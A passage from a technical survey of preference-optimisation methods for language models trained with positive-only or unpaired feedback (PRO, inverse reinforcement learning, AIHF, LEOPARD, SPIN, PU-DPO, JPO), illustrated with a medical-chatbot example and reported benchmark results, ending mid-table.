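Guo and colleagues argue that losing track of individual responses inside H does little harm, because their total probability is fixed and most are so improbable that a moderate increase would leave them rare. But that total is almost 1, which leaves room for nearly any redistribution. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, probability moved from refusals to compliance. Most possible refusals and compliant answers would be unlabelled, so most of such a shift would happen inside H and leave the regulariser unchanged. PRO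 would still hold up the probability of the labelled refusals, which might protect similar refusals because the same parameters produce them.

### How large α must be

If the regulariser is too weak, no best policy exists. In the condition above, σ never reaches 1, so the left side stays below α(1 − μ(y))/2. If the labels make the right side larger than that, training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by raising the likelihood of a good response relative to the others.

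In the worked pair, each response makes up half the labelled data and has a regulariser weight of ⅓, so μ̂/μ is 1.5. The preferred response's score is ¼, because it beats the rejected response and ties with itself. The right side is therefore 0.375, which the left side can reach only if α is greater than 1.125. The example used twice this minimum. Guo and colleagues prove a sufficient condition of this kind, so a developer can choose α to guarantee that an optimum exists.

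The constants α and β both limit how far the policy moves. The regulariser has no gradient at the start of training, so α does not affect the initial push, but α does determine where training stops and how hard the loss pulls a response back after it overshoots. Raising β also lowers the log-ratio at which training stops, but it strengthens the initial push.

### A prompt with one good answer

A doctor's answer has no rejected response, but PRO can compare it with H. Whether the model learns from that comparison depends on how the software computes the score. For single labels, Guo and colleagues define the score as the label minus the average label, and their theory considers one prompt at a time. If the answer's label is +½ and no other response to that prompt has a label, the average is also +½ and the score is zero. Under the theorem, the answer's likelihood would then change by the same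 factor as that of unlabelled text. A user-reported answer would also score zero, so the model would learn nothing from either record. NCA has the same problem when a prompt has only one response.

The appendix on implementation describes a different calculation. It treats each response with a good or bad label as a separate record, and the label enters the loss without any centring step. With the hyper response's reward at zero, the general loss becomes

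L = −s r̂(y) + a K(r̂(y)), with s = +½ for a good response and −½ for a bad one

The constant a combines α with the regulariser weights. A positive-only example now produces a gradient. If a = 1, its loss equals −log σ(βρ) apart from a constant, which is exactly the workaround that sets the missing rejected reward to zero. That loss keeps raising the response's probability. If a is greater than 1, training stops when

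r̂(y) = log[(a + 1)/(a − 1)]

With a = 2 and β = 0.1, the target is an implicit reward of 1.10, or a log-ratio of 11. The table compares the weights on a good response at different log-ratios, with KTO's baseline at zero. A negative weight means training lowers the response's probability.

| Log-ratio ρ | KTO | Zero-reward loss (a = 1) | PRO with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.126 |
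| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.012 | −0.026 |
| 40 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | −0.046 |

Unlike KTO, PRO therefore gives the most weight to good responses that have lost probability. If refusal training lowered the likelihood of a doctor's answer, PRO would raise it again. But a mislabelled or unlearnable record also keeps a large weight.

The target is the same for every good response, which is hard to justify. In the earlier example, the best policy made a good response 1.11 times as probable on an easy question and about 100 times as probable on a hard one. PRO with a = 2 would make both about 60,000 times as probable. Because the target also applies to the whole response, reaching it requires each token of a 40-token response to become about 32 per cent more probable on average, but each token of a 400-token response only about 3 per cent.

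For the medical chatbot, the choice of average has a large effect. Suppose the team splits its 1,000 refusal pairs into single labelled responses and adds 19,000 doctors' answers.

| Average subtracted from the labels | Doctor's answer | Preferred refusal | Rejected refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for each prompt | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average for the whole dataset | +0.048 | +0.048 | −0.952 |
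| None, as in the appendix | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If scores are averaged by prompt, the doctors' answers contribute nothing. Averaging over the whole dataset lets them contribute but gives each rejected refusal 20 times the weight of a good response, the same imbalance that KTO's class weights would create. Using the labels unchanged gives both responses in a refusal pair equal weight and also lets the doctors' answers contribute. But the scores then no longer average zero, so the theorem no longer supports the loss, and most updates on this dataset would push probabilities up.

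The team could instead keep the refusals as pairs and use single labels only for the doctors' answers. The general PRO loss gives each response in a pair an initial weight of 0.0125 and each doctor's answer 0.05, so the team would have to multiply the pair loss by four to make the initial weights equal.

### Tests with few good or few bad responses

Guo and colleagues evaluated PRO by training Pythia-6.9B on the dialogue dataset Anthropic-HH and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. The experiments covered preference pairs, good or bad labels, and numerical scores. In the introduction to the 2025 preprint, they describe PRO as comparable to or better than DPO and several methods built for one type of label. They make a stronger claim in the abstract of the conference version, reporting "consistent superiority" across all three types of feedback.

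On Anthropic-HH, KTO's average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6. This complicates comparisons of win rates, because judges often favour longer answers.

The most relevant test for unpaired data used Pythia-6.9B and Anthropic-HH, with each response labelled good or bad. The researchers removed 99 per cent of the good responses and kept all the bad ones.

| Method | Good responses kept | Win rate (per cent) |
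|---|---|---|
| PRO, α not retuned | 1 per cent | 5.57 |
| KTO | 1 per cent | 22.56 |
| PRO, α = 17.5 | 1 per cent | 57.21 |
| PRO | All | 53.37 |

Without retuning, PRO did far worse than KTO. The loss formula suggests why. With 100 bad responses for every good one, nearly every update pushes text down, and the model's shared parameters can carry good responses down too. A larger α makes training stop sooner. In the single-response loss with β = 0.1, raising a from 2 to 10 moves the stopping point for a bad response from a log-ratio of −11 to one of −2. (The α in the experiments is a rescaled coefficient, so 17.5 is not comparable with the minimum of 1.125 in the worked pair.)

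The retuned model scored 3.84 points higher than the one trained on all the data. Probably the setting for the full dataset was not the best one, or the difference is partly noise, since discarding good responses is unlikely to have helped. KTO's result may also depend on tuning, because Ethayarajh and colleagues got good results after removing 90 per cent of good responses and raising the weight on the rest.

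Guo and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping all the good responses and 1 per cent of the bad ones. This is closer to the chatbot's dataset, which has 20 good responses for every bad one. The single-response loss is symmetrical, so the danger here is that training pushes up the likelihood of nearly every response, and α again determines where the rise stops. But a larger α also limits how much the model can learn from each good response, which matters more when good responses make up most of the data. The paper's main claim about extreme imbalance, that PRO can perform about as well as it does on balanced data, applies only to the case with few good responses.

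Both tests vary the balance between good and bad labels within one dialogue dataset. Neither combines preference pairs with positive-only examples or takes the good answers from a different source or subject. The split-dataset test suggested earlier deletes the rejected response from a random half of the pairs. A team running it would need to choose α separately for the pairs and the positive-only examples. The result for PRO without retuning suggests that, if the team reused the α chosen for pairs, a poor score might come from that α rather than from the method.

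## Learning one reward from demonstrations and comparisons

PRO and the pointwise methods use losses that can accept positive-only examples. Another approach treats such an example as evidence about a reward. A doctor who writes an answer for the medical chatbot presumably thinks it is better than the alternatives, and a reviewer who prefers one refusal to another makes the same kind of judgement. If both judgements reflect a single reward function r(x, y), a developer can fit it to both demonstrations and comparisons, then train the policy on that reward.

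### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that explains observed behaviour. Researchers in robotics use it because copying an expert's actions works badly on long tasks. A small mistake takes the robot into situations that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes further mistakes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to SFT, since a language model also builds its answer one step at a time.

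Behaviour alone doesn't determine the reward. If every response had a reward of zero, any behaviour would be optimal. Many versions of IRL therefore assume that the expert chooses responses at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with their reward. For language models, this is the best-policy formula from the derivation of DPO, and it gives a demonstration y the log-likelihood

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

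The partition function Z(x), which keeps positive-only examples out of DPO, appears here in full. Nobody can compute it, but its gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is

(1/β) [∇r(x, y) − E ∇r(x, y′)], with y′ drawn from π_r

A developer can estimate this by sampling. Training raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of whatever the policy currently writes. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose the doctor writes C and all rewards start at zero. The first step changes the rewards of A, B and C in the proportions −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8. B loses reward because the policy often writes it, even if a doctor would find it acceptable.

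### SFT as implicit reward learning

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that SFT already fits a reward in this way. The conclusion follows quickly if we replace r(x, y) in the log-likelihood above with β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Everything cancels except log π_θ(y|x), which is the SFT objective.

Their own derivation is longer. They start with the problem of finding a policy that matches the expert's distribution of responses while staying close to the reference model, then rewrite it as a search over rewards. The result depends on how they measure the distance between the policy's distribution and the expert's. With total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, they get the SFT loss.

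That step uses a formula for total variation that is valid only while the rewards stay between −½ and ½. With β = 0.1, the formula fails once the log-ratio of a demonstration exceeds that of some other response by more than 10, and ordinary SFT can easily exceed that gap. The shorter derivation avoids this problem, but it also shows that the claim is weak. Every policy that gives each response some probability is the best policy for some reward, so any training method could be described as learning a reward.

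The theory is more useful for what it suggests about SFT. The reference model enters the final objective only as a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient and nothing keeps the policy close to it. Wang and colleagues tried to compensate by lowering the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B. After DPO, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent for Llama and from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent for Mistral. However, when SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, replaced DPO on Mistral, the score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, fell from 22.6 to 14.9. Ren and Sutherland had also already found that long SFT makes the later fall in likelihood worse, which is a simpler explanation for the gains.

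Other distance measures give SFT losses with a built-in limit. If u is the log-ratio plus a term for the value of the prompt, the Pearson χ² version maximises u − u²/4, which peaks at u = 2. Mistral scored slightly lower after this form of SFT than after ordinary SFT (6.2 against 6.7 per cent), but higher after subsequent DPO (23.1 against 21.5). For positive-only data, this means the model that imitates best isn't necessarily the best starting point for preference training.

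### A separate reward model for demonstrations

If SFT maximises the same likelihood, a separate reward model can help in only two ways. It may generalise to responses nobody demonstrated, and it lets reinforcement learning train the policy on its own output instead of the expert's.

Zeng and colleagues tested this without any preference labels. In each round, they trained the reward model to score demonstrations above the current policy's responses, then trained the policy to score higher on it. On the summarisation task, a 1-billion-parameter model won 24 per cent of comparisons with the model that wrote the demonstrations after SFT on 10,000 of them, and 33 per cent after the IRL rounds.

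The demonstrations, however, came from a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained by RLHF on human preferences, so the student depended on preference labels indirectly even though it was not trained on them. The result is good evidence that a reward model can extract more from good demonstrations than SFT does, but weaker evidence that developers can do without comparisons.

A second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraChat, a set of conversations. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.37 to 6.60 after two rounds. The table shows how often the reward model scored the better of two responses higher on RewardBench, a public test.

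| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before IRL | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| After one round | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 |
| After two rounds | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 |

The reward model's accuracy on safety dropped to no better than chance, and Zeng and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the conversations contain too few refusals to teach a reward model to prefer them. The doctors' answers wouldn't teach this preference either, so the reward model would have to learn it from the refusal pairs.

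Zeng and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this kind of failure. They prove that a finite set of demonstrations gives a good estimate of the true objective if rewards and reference log-probabilities are bounded. The proof concerns the number of demonstrations and assumes that an expert wrote them. It also assumes a reward function fixed in advance, whereas training picks the reward that best fits these particular demonstrations.

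### Fitting both kinds of data with AIHF

Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF) adds the comparisons. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, set it up as a problem with two levels. The upper level chooses the reward that maximises

w₁ E_demos[log π_r(y|x)] + E_pairs[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where w₁ is the weight on the demonstrations. The lower level requires π_r to be the best policy for that reward, under the usual KL penalty. Solving the lower level completely before every change to the reward would be far too slow, so the algorithm alternates:

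1. Keep the reward fixed and improve the policy with PPO or a similar method.
2. Draw a demonstration y and a preference pair from the data, and sample a response y′ from the current policy.
3. Move the reward model's parameters in the direction w₁[∇r(y) − ∇r(y′)] + σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)) [∇r(y_w) − ∇r(y_l)].

Li and colleagues prove that this settles at a stationary point, where small changes no longer help. That needn't be the best solution.

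Setting w₁ to zero separates the two levels and gives RLHF, in which the reward depends only on the comparisons and the policy only on the reward. Li and colleagues obtain the other special case, the sum of SFT and DPO losses, by relaxing the lower-level requirement, and call it Direct AIHF. If the reward model could represent any function, this relaxation would be unnecessary. Substituting the implicit reward would turn the first term into w₁ log π_θ(y|x) and the second into −L_DPO, so the two-level problem and the summed loss would have the same solution. As with demonstrations alone, the two-level method can therefore improve on the summed loss only through how the reward network generalises and what the policy learns from its own samples.

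### Unbalanced data

The case for a shared reward is strongest when one kind of data is scarce. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two equally good responses, so an ideal policy would give each half the time. Their first dataset has 100 demonstrations, split evenly between the two responses, and ten comparisons, of which the first response wins six by chance. RLHF multiplies the odds from SFT by the odds from the comparisons, so ten noisy comparisons are enough to make the policy give the first response 60 per cent of the time. AIHF in effect pools all 110 records. The last row of the table is an added example in which most of the demonstrators are wrong. In this example, 70 of 100 doctors recommend an outdated dose, and reviewers prefer the correct one in nine of ten comparisons. All rows use β = 1.

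| Demonstrations of the first response | Comparisons it wins | RLHF | AIHF | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 6 of 10 | 50 of 100 | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 30 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 79% | 35% | Near 100% |

Pooling protects the policy from noise, but it also lets many mediocre demonstrations outweigh a few good comparisons. Cutting each demonstration's weight to a tenth would raise AIHF's figure in the last row to 60 per cent. But the team would have to know that the doctors were unreliable to choose that weight, and they couldn't learn that from the fitting procedure.

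The pooling also assumes that demonstrators and reviewers are equally noisy. If reviewers choose one answer over another 60 per cent of the time, the model predicts that doctors who write one of the two will write that answer 60 per cent of the time. If a careful doctor always writes the slightly better answer, the model treats this as evidence of a very strong preference.

### AIHF on language models and robots

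Li and colleagues first trained small Pythia models on Anthropic-HH, using 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs, and scored the results with a separate reward model. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,100 UltraFeedback pairs, and measured its average accuracy on six standard tests.

| Method | Pythia-1B, 5,000 pairs | Pythia-1B, 10,000 pairs | Mistral-7B |
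|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.463 | 0.474 | 63.19 |
| RLHF | 0.710 | 0.896 | – |
| Direct AIHF | 0.752 | 0.798 | 64.29 |
| AIHF | 1.167 | 1.190 | 64.75 |

Halving the number of pairs lowered RLHF's score by about a fifth but barely lowered AIHF's, as expected from the pooling argument. The demonstrations in these runs were the preferred responses from pairs in the same dataset, so they matched the comparisons in topic and style.

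The Mistral run is closer to the chatbot's situation, because the two kinds of data came from different sources. In that run, AIHF's lead over the summed loss shrinks to less than half a point. The summed loss did best with the smallest of the three weights tried, 0.0001. If the software sums log-probabilities and β is 0.1, the demonstration term starts with a five-hundredth of the DPO term's weight, so the demonstrations probably don't account for much of the 1.1-point gain over DPO. The learned reward model scored 72.6 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 71.2 per cent for one fitted to comparisons alone, but all of that gain came from reasoning questions, and the safety score hardly changed.

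In the robot experiments, Li and colleagues controlled data quality by training an expert for each of three simulated robots and saving copies during training. The best copies supplied 10,000 demonstrations, and the poor and middling ones supplied 20,000 comparisons. For a one-legged hopping robot, the demonstrations earned an average reward of 3,560, compared with 3,025 for the preferred attempts in the comparisons and 2,345 for the rejected ones. RLHF started from a policy that already imitated the demonstrations and failed to improve on it, because a reward learned from mediocre attempts provided little useful guidance. AIHF started from a random policy and overtook RLHF.

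A test on film reviews suggests another reason for the difference. Li and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons, and checked each reward model on responses from the policy it had trained. AIHF's scores were distributed much like the true scores, while RLHF's matched them poorly. AIHF keeps updating its reward model on the policy's latest responses, so it has a chance to correct scores that the policy has begun to exploit.

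Both experiments are designed so that the demonstrations are the best data. They show what AIHF gains when its main assumption holds, but neither tests AIHF with good comparisons and poor demonstrations.

### Rankings with positive and negative demonstrations

AIHF cannot use an answer that a user reported but nobody corrected, whereas LEOPARD can. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) develops LEOPARD for reinforcement learning in general. The method turns every kind of feedback into a partial ranking, which need not order every pair of items. A preference ranks one attempt above another. A positive demonstration ranks above all of the agent's own attempts, and a negative demonstration ranks below them. The method can also use a ranking of the demonstrations against each other, if one is available.

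Each item in a ranking contributes the probability of choosing it from a set that contains the item and everything below it:

P(i) = exp(c r_i) / [exp(c r_i) + Σ exp(c r_k)], summed over all k ranked below i

The constant c describes how reliable the feedback is. For a single pair, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the current reward model assigns 2 to a doctor's answer, 1 and 0 to two of the chatbot's attempts, and −1 to a harmful answer. With c = 1, the doctor's answer has a probability of 0.64, and the two attempts have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. The harmful answer has no term of its own because nothing ranks below it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these three probabilities, which is 0.88.

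Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below log 2, or about 0.693, the reward model orders every ranked pair correctly. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the reward model in the example orders every pair correctly with a higher loss. A dataset with thousands of noisy comparisons will rarely meet it, because the loss adds up over all the feedback.

Training cycles through collecting new attempts and preferences, refitting the reward model and training the agent. The researchers tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each and feedback generated from the true reward. With half the usual number of both preferences and positive demonstrations, it beat an adversarial imitation method and the common approach of IRL followed by RLHF on every task. On Half Cheetah, a running robot, LEOPARD scored 5,650, while the better of the other two methods scored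 1,540. LEOPARD also used rankings among the demonstrations, which the other methods couldn't.

The next comparison varied the kinds of feedback while keeping the overall amount roughly constant.

| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Preferences and positives | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
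| Positives and negatives | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Positive demonstrations alone did best on two of the four tasks, and replacing some of them with negative ones worsened results on three. The exception was Cliff Walking, where an agent must cross a grid without falling off the edge, so a demonstration of what to avoid is useful. According to the paper's text, using all three kinds of feedback gave the best result on this task, but its table shows otherwise. The researchers also removed up to three outlying runs per setting for this task. The negative demonstrations came from agents trained to earn as little reward as possible, whereas a chatbot's reported errors would be far less extreme and probably more informative.

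The ranking rule also failed in Cliff Walking. An untrained agent falls off the cliff so often that its attempts can be as bad as the negative demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues had to drop the claim that the attempts were better. Late in training, the ranking of positive demonstrations could fail too. LEOPARD ranks a positive demonstration above the agent's current and future attempts, so if the agent outperforms the demonstrator, the reward model learns to score the agent's best attempts too low. For a chatbot that starts from a strong model, this could happen early.

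Brown and colleagues write that LEOPARD could be applied straightforwardly to language models, but they haven't tried it.

### Sampling costs and imperfect demonstrators

The summed loss needs two models in memory and no sampling. Nested training also needs a reward model and sampled responses, and generating responses is far slower than training on them. With PPO, it typically uses four models in all. Li and colleagues couldn't run PPO on their 7-billion-parameter model with eight 40-gigabyte processors, so they instead ran repeated rounds of DPO on the policy's own best and worst responses, as scored by the reward model.

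A gain of less than half a point on the Mistral benchmarks doesn't justify that, and most teams should probably try the summed loss first, though it may also fail. Wang and colleagues expected joint training of SFT and DPO to be natural because the two share an implicit reward, but they report that their attempts failed.

A reward model has one advantage over any summed loss, because it can score responses to prompts that have no recorded answer. The medical team's logs presumably contain many of these. The quality of the scores depends on what the model learned from the doctors, which may be their style instead of the right doses. The team can check this with little work before any reinforcement learning by holding back some of the doctors' answers from training, changing only the dose in a copy of each, and seeing which version the reward model scores higher.

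## Supplying the missing comparison

Adding a rejected response to a positive-only example makes it an ordinary preference pair for DPO, and β log Z(x) cancels as usual. For example, the rejected response could be a copy of a doctor's answer with the dose changed, which can also test a reward model. It is hard to find rejected responses that are worse in a way worth learning. Placeholder responses, for instance, are too easy to tell apart from real answers. A developer can instead sample a response from the model, edit an existing answer, or compare answers to different prompts. Semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO) needs no second response and compares each answer with an estimated threshold.

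### Rejecting the model's own answers

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes the rejected response from the model itself. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample an answer y′ to every prompt from the current model π_t.
2. Train with the DPO loss, using the demonstration as the preferred response, y′ as the rejected one and π_t as the reference model.
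3. Use the trained model as π_t in the next round.

The first training step is, on average, ordinary imitation. The average of ∇ log π_t(y′|x) over the model's own samples is zero, which leaves only the gradient term for the demonstration, with a weight of β/2. The samples begin to affect the average update once the policy has moved away from π_t.

If training runs to the end of a round, the DPO loss has an exact solution. With p(y|x) for the demonstrators' distribution, it is

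π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · [p(y|x)/π_t(y|x)]^(1/β)

Suppose the model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while doctors write them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With β = 1, one round reproduces the doctors' distribution. With β = 2, the first round gives 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, and later rounds converge to the doctors' distribution. With β = 0.1, the exponent 1/β is 10, and C's probability rises to 0.9998, compared with the doctors' 0.5. A small β is therefore safe only if training stops early in each round.

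SPIN stops changing the model when its distribution matches the doctors', which is also the target of SFT. It cannot detect when an answer is better than the demonstration. If C is the best response and the model comes to write it 70 per cent of the time, SPIN lowers its probability, because doctors write it only half the time. Even before the distributions match, if a sampled answer is better than the doctor's on 30 per cent of prompts, 30 per cent of the pairs train the model to prefer the worse answer.

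The two responses in a SPIN pair also come from different sources. Wang and colleagues concluded in *More is Less* that such pairs can teach a model superficial differences between the two sources. For example, a chatbot trained this way on doctors' answers could learn to write like a doctor without getting more doses right.

DITTO (Shaikh et al., 2024) is meant for a handful of demonstrations from one person. It ranks each demonstration above the model's samples, and samples from later versions of the model above those from earlier ones. One demonstration and ten samples from each of three versions therefore give 30 comparisons with the demonstration and 300 between versions. However, the 300 comparisons rely on each version improving on the last. As with LEOPARD, ranking the demonstration above the model's samples is wrong once the model writes something better.

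### Choosing rejected responses by their scores

A reward model can remove some of the false labels if the developer uses it to score several sampled answers and rejects the lowest-scoring one. If the model being trained has become exactly as good as the doctors, so that any ranking of their answers is equally likely, a single random sample is better than the doctor's answer half the time. The worst of eight samples is better only if the doctor's answer ranks last of the nine, which happens 11 per cent of the time.

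This calculation assumes a perfect reward model. Real ones make errors, and choosing the lowest-scoring answer tends to select ones that were wrongly marked down. Very poor answers are also easy to tell from good ones, so the model being trained may learn little from them. A developer could instead require a minimum gap in score, but fewer samples would qualify as the model improved. Pang and colleagues' supply of pairs shrank for a similar reason.

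Lee and colleagues tested two such methods as baselines for SSPO. Semi-supervised reward modelling (SSRM) fits a reward model to a small set of pairs, uses it to label further pairs, and keeps those on which its confidence exceeds 80 per cent (a reward gap of at least 1.39 under the Bradley-Terry formula). Spread Preference Annotation (SPA) generates both responses to each new prompt and ranks them by DPO's implicit reward. With 611 preference pairs from UltraFeedback and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.9 per cent for SSRM, 17.0 for DPO without extra comparisons, and 18.2 for SPA. With 6,113 pairs, the figures were 16.2, 18.0 and 19.1. The extra comparisons added about one percentage point at best, perhaps because a reward learned from so few pairs ranks responses unreliably.

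Once a prompt has several scored responses, a developer can use more than one as a rejected response. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *MPPO*, took the highest-scoring of four responses as preferred and the other three as rejected. With p for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, their most successful loss is

L = −log σ(3p_w − p_1 − p_2 − p_3)

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 21.6 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 15.9 for DPO and 23.4 for SimPO. On MT-Bench it beat DPO by 0.23 points and SimPO by 0.19. The extra rejected responses may have helped, but the loss also differs from DPO's in other ways. When Xie and colleagues instead trained each response's probability to match its own score, the model did worse on MT-Bench than before preference training, and the probabilities of good and bad responses had both risen.

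### Editing an answer

Sampling gives little control over how two responses differ. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2024) address this with *contrastive revisions*, in which a stronger model improves a weaker model's answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original becomes the rejected one.

A team with doctors' answers can run the edit in the other direction. Suppose a doctor writes that an adult may take 500 mg every six hours, and an editing model changes the dose to 5,000 mg. Every token before the dose has the same probability in both answers, so those tokens cancel in the margin. What remains is the difference in the dose and in how it affects the probabilities of later tokens. Authorship is no longer an easy shortcut, as long as the edits leave no recognisable style.

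Near-identical responses bring back the risk of likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues found the worst displacement in pairs with high CHES scores. When the two responses' sums of hidden embeddings are almost equal, the score is close to zero, which is the highest possible value for two sums of equal magnitude. A supervised term on the doctor's answer would counteract the displacement.

The labels in edited pairs stay correct even after the model becomes better than the demonstrator, because 5,000 mg is still wrong. But the pairs stop being useful, for two reasons. If the model would almost never write 5,000 mg, the loss pushes down text that is already unlikely, which is when squeezing is strongest. And the model cannot learn how to improve on a doctor's answer from a damaged copy of it.

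Pan and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the preferred responses matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones has a limited effect. That would suit a team that has excellent answers but only a rough idea of how to make worse versions of them. However, other properties of the responses also matter. In *More is Less*, their source had a large effect on safety, and *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* found that models learned much more from plausible errors than from other negatives. A team can probably tolerate some variation in how bad its rejected answers are, but should take care over how they differ from the good ones.

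### When a supposed error is true

An edited dose is definitely wrong, but extra information may not be. Suppose the chatbot adds a warning about alcohol that the doctor left out. A method that prefers the doctor's answer would penalise the warning even if it is correct. The rejected response would then be a *false negative*, meaning a good answer labelled as bad.

Radiology reports contain many omissions of this kind. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) asked radiologists to review X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset and compared their findings with the original reports.

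| Finding | Present but not in the report | Unreported cases in which it was present |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Partly collapsed lung | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

These rates may be too high, because a finding counted as present if either of two radiologists thought it probable. The figure for enlarged hearts also comes from only 32 cases. Reports omit some findings for ordinary reasons. For example, when a doctor orders an X-ray to check the position of a tube, the report may not mention a slightly enlarged heart.

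The researchers turn each image and its report into a preference pair. Their starting model drafts a report, and an editing model corrects the draft against the original. The editing model then writes two versions, one that mentions a given finding and one that leaves it out. If the original report mentions the finding, the first version is preferred. If it doesn't, ordinary DPO would treat the second as preferred, which would teach the model to repeat the omission.

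Their method, PU-DPO, treats unreported findings as unlabelled instead of absent. Let z be the margin of the version with the finding over the version without it, and α the share of images that really show the finding. If every such image has the same chance of being reported, the reported cases are a fair sample of all true cases, and the error-free loss equals

L = α E_reported[−log σ(z)] − α E_reported[−log σ(−z)] + E_all[−log σ(−z)]

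The last term treats every image as if the finding were absent. The middle term subtracts the part of that penalty that falls on true cases, and the first term rewards mentioning the finding in those cases. Since log σ(z) and log σ(−z) differ by z, the first two terms simplify to −α E_reported[z]. Reported cases therefore receive a constant push towards mentioning the finding, which offsets the wrong push away from mentioning it in unreported cases. The last two terms together estimate a penalty, which a small batch could make negative, so the software keeps their sum from falling below zero.

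Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate this with a batch of 64 images, 32 of them with reported findings, and α = 0.6, so about 6.4 true cases are unreported. They suppose the model prefers the version that mentions the finding with probability 0.9 in true cases and 0.2 in the others. The table gives the average push towards mentioning the finding, leaving out the factor β. The column for ordinary DPO weights every image equally.

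| Images | Correct labels | Ordinary DPO | PU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| Unreported cases | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| All true cases | +0.06 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Finding absent | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Only a sixth of the true cases are unreported, but under ordinary DPO they outweigh the reported ones. DPO gives most weight to pairs that contradict the model, and the model is already confident about the reported cases.

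To test the method with known errors, the researchers removed up to 30 per cent of the true findings from the training reports. Ordinary DPO missed more findings as the omissions increased. PU-DPO still detected 76 to 77 per cent of findings at the highest omission rate, and raised about as few false alarms. In this test the researchers supplied the correct value of α.

The results on real omissions are less certain. On 500 X-rays labelled by a panel of five radiologists, PU-DPO recovered more unreported findings than DPO did, but the researchers say the sample is too small to establish a consistent improvement. It did not help with enlarged hearts, where reported and unreported cases looked measurably different, so the reported ones were not a fair sample. The method also needs an estimate of α for real data. Too high a value encourages false alarms, so the researchers recommend erring on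 the low side.

The team could apply the same idea to the chatbot's samples by treating them as unlabelled instead of rejected, and asking doctors to review a few hundred to estimate how many are as good as the demonstrations. But doctors probably omit minor warnings more often than important ones, which would violate the fair-sample assumption, just as mild cases of an enlarged heart may have done.

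### Comparing answers to different questions

People can also compare answers to two different prompts and judge which responds better to its own prompt. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collect such judgements and train on them with joint preference optimisation (JPO). A dataset with one answer per prompt is enough, because people can compare each answer with an answer to another prompt.

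The loss replaces the probability of a response with the joint probability of the prompt and the response:

L = −log σ(β log[π_θ(x_w, y_w)/π_ref(x_w, y_w)] − β log[π_θ(x_l, y_l)/π_ref(x_l, y_l)])

The joint probability is π(x) · π(y|x), so when the two prompts are identical their probabilities cancel and the loss reduces to DPO's. When the prompts differ, JPO avoids the usual problem with Z(x) because the KL-penalised objective applies to the whole text, prompt and answer together. A single normalising constant then covers every possible text and cancels between any two records.

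The drawback is that the model also learns to predict prompts. Making the preferred record's prompt more probable lowers the loss without improving the answers. If the prompt is a 300-token forum post and the answer is a 40-token summary, 300 of the 340 token log-probabilities in the loss come from the post.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on summaries of Reddit posts and on dialogue. ChatGPT supplied the training preferences and judged the results against the datasets' own answers. The table gives win rates, averaged over three runs and three sampling temperatures.

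| Training | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
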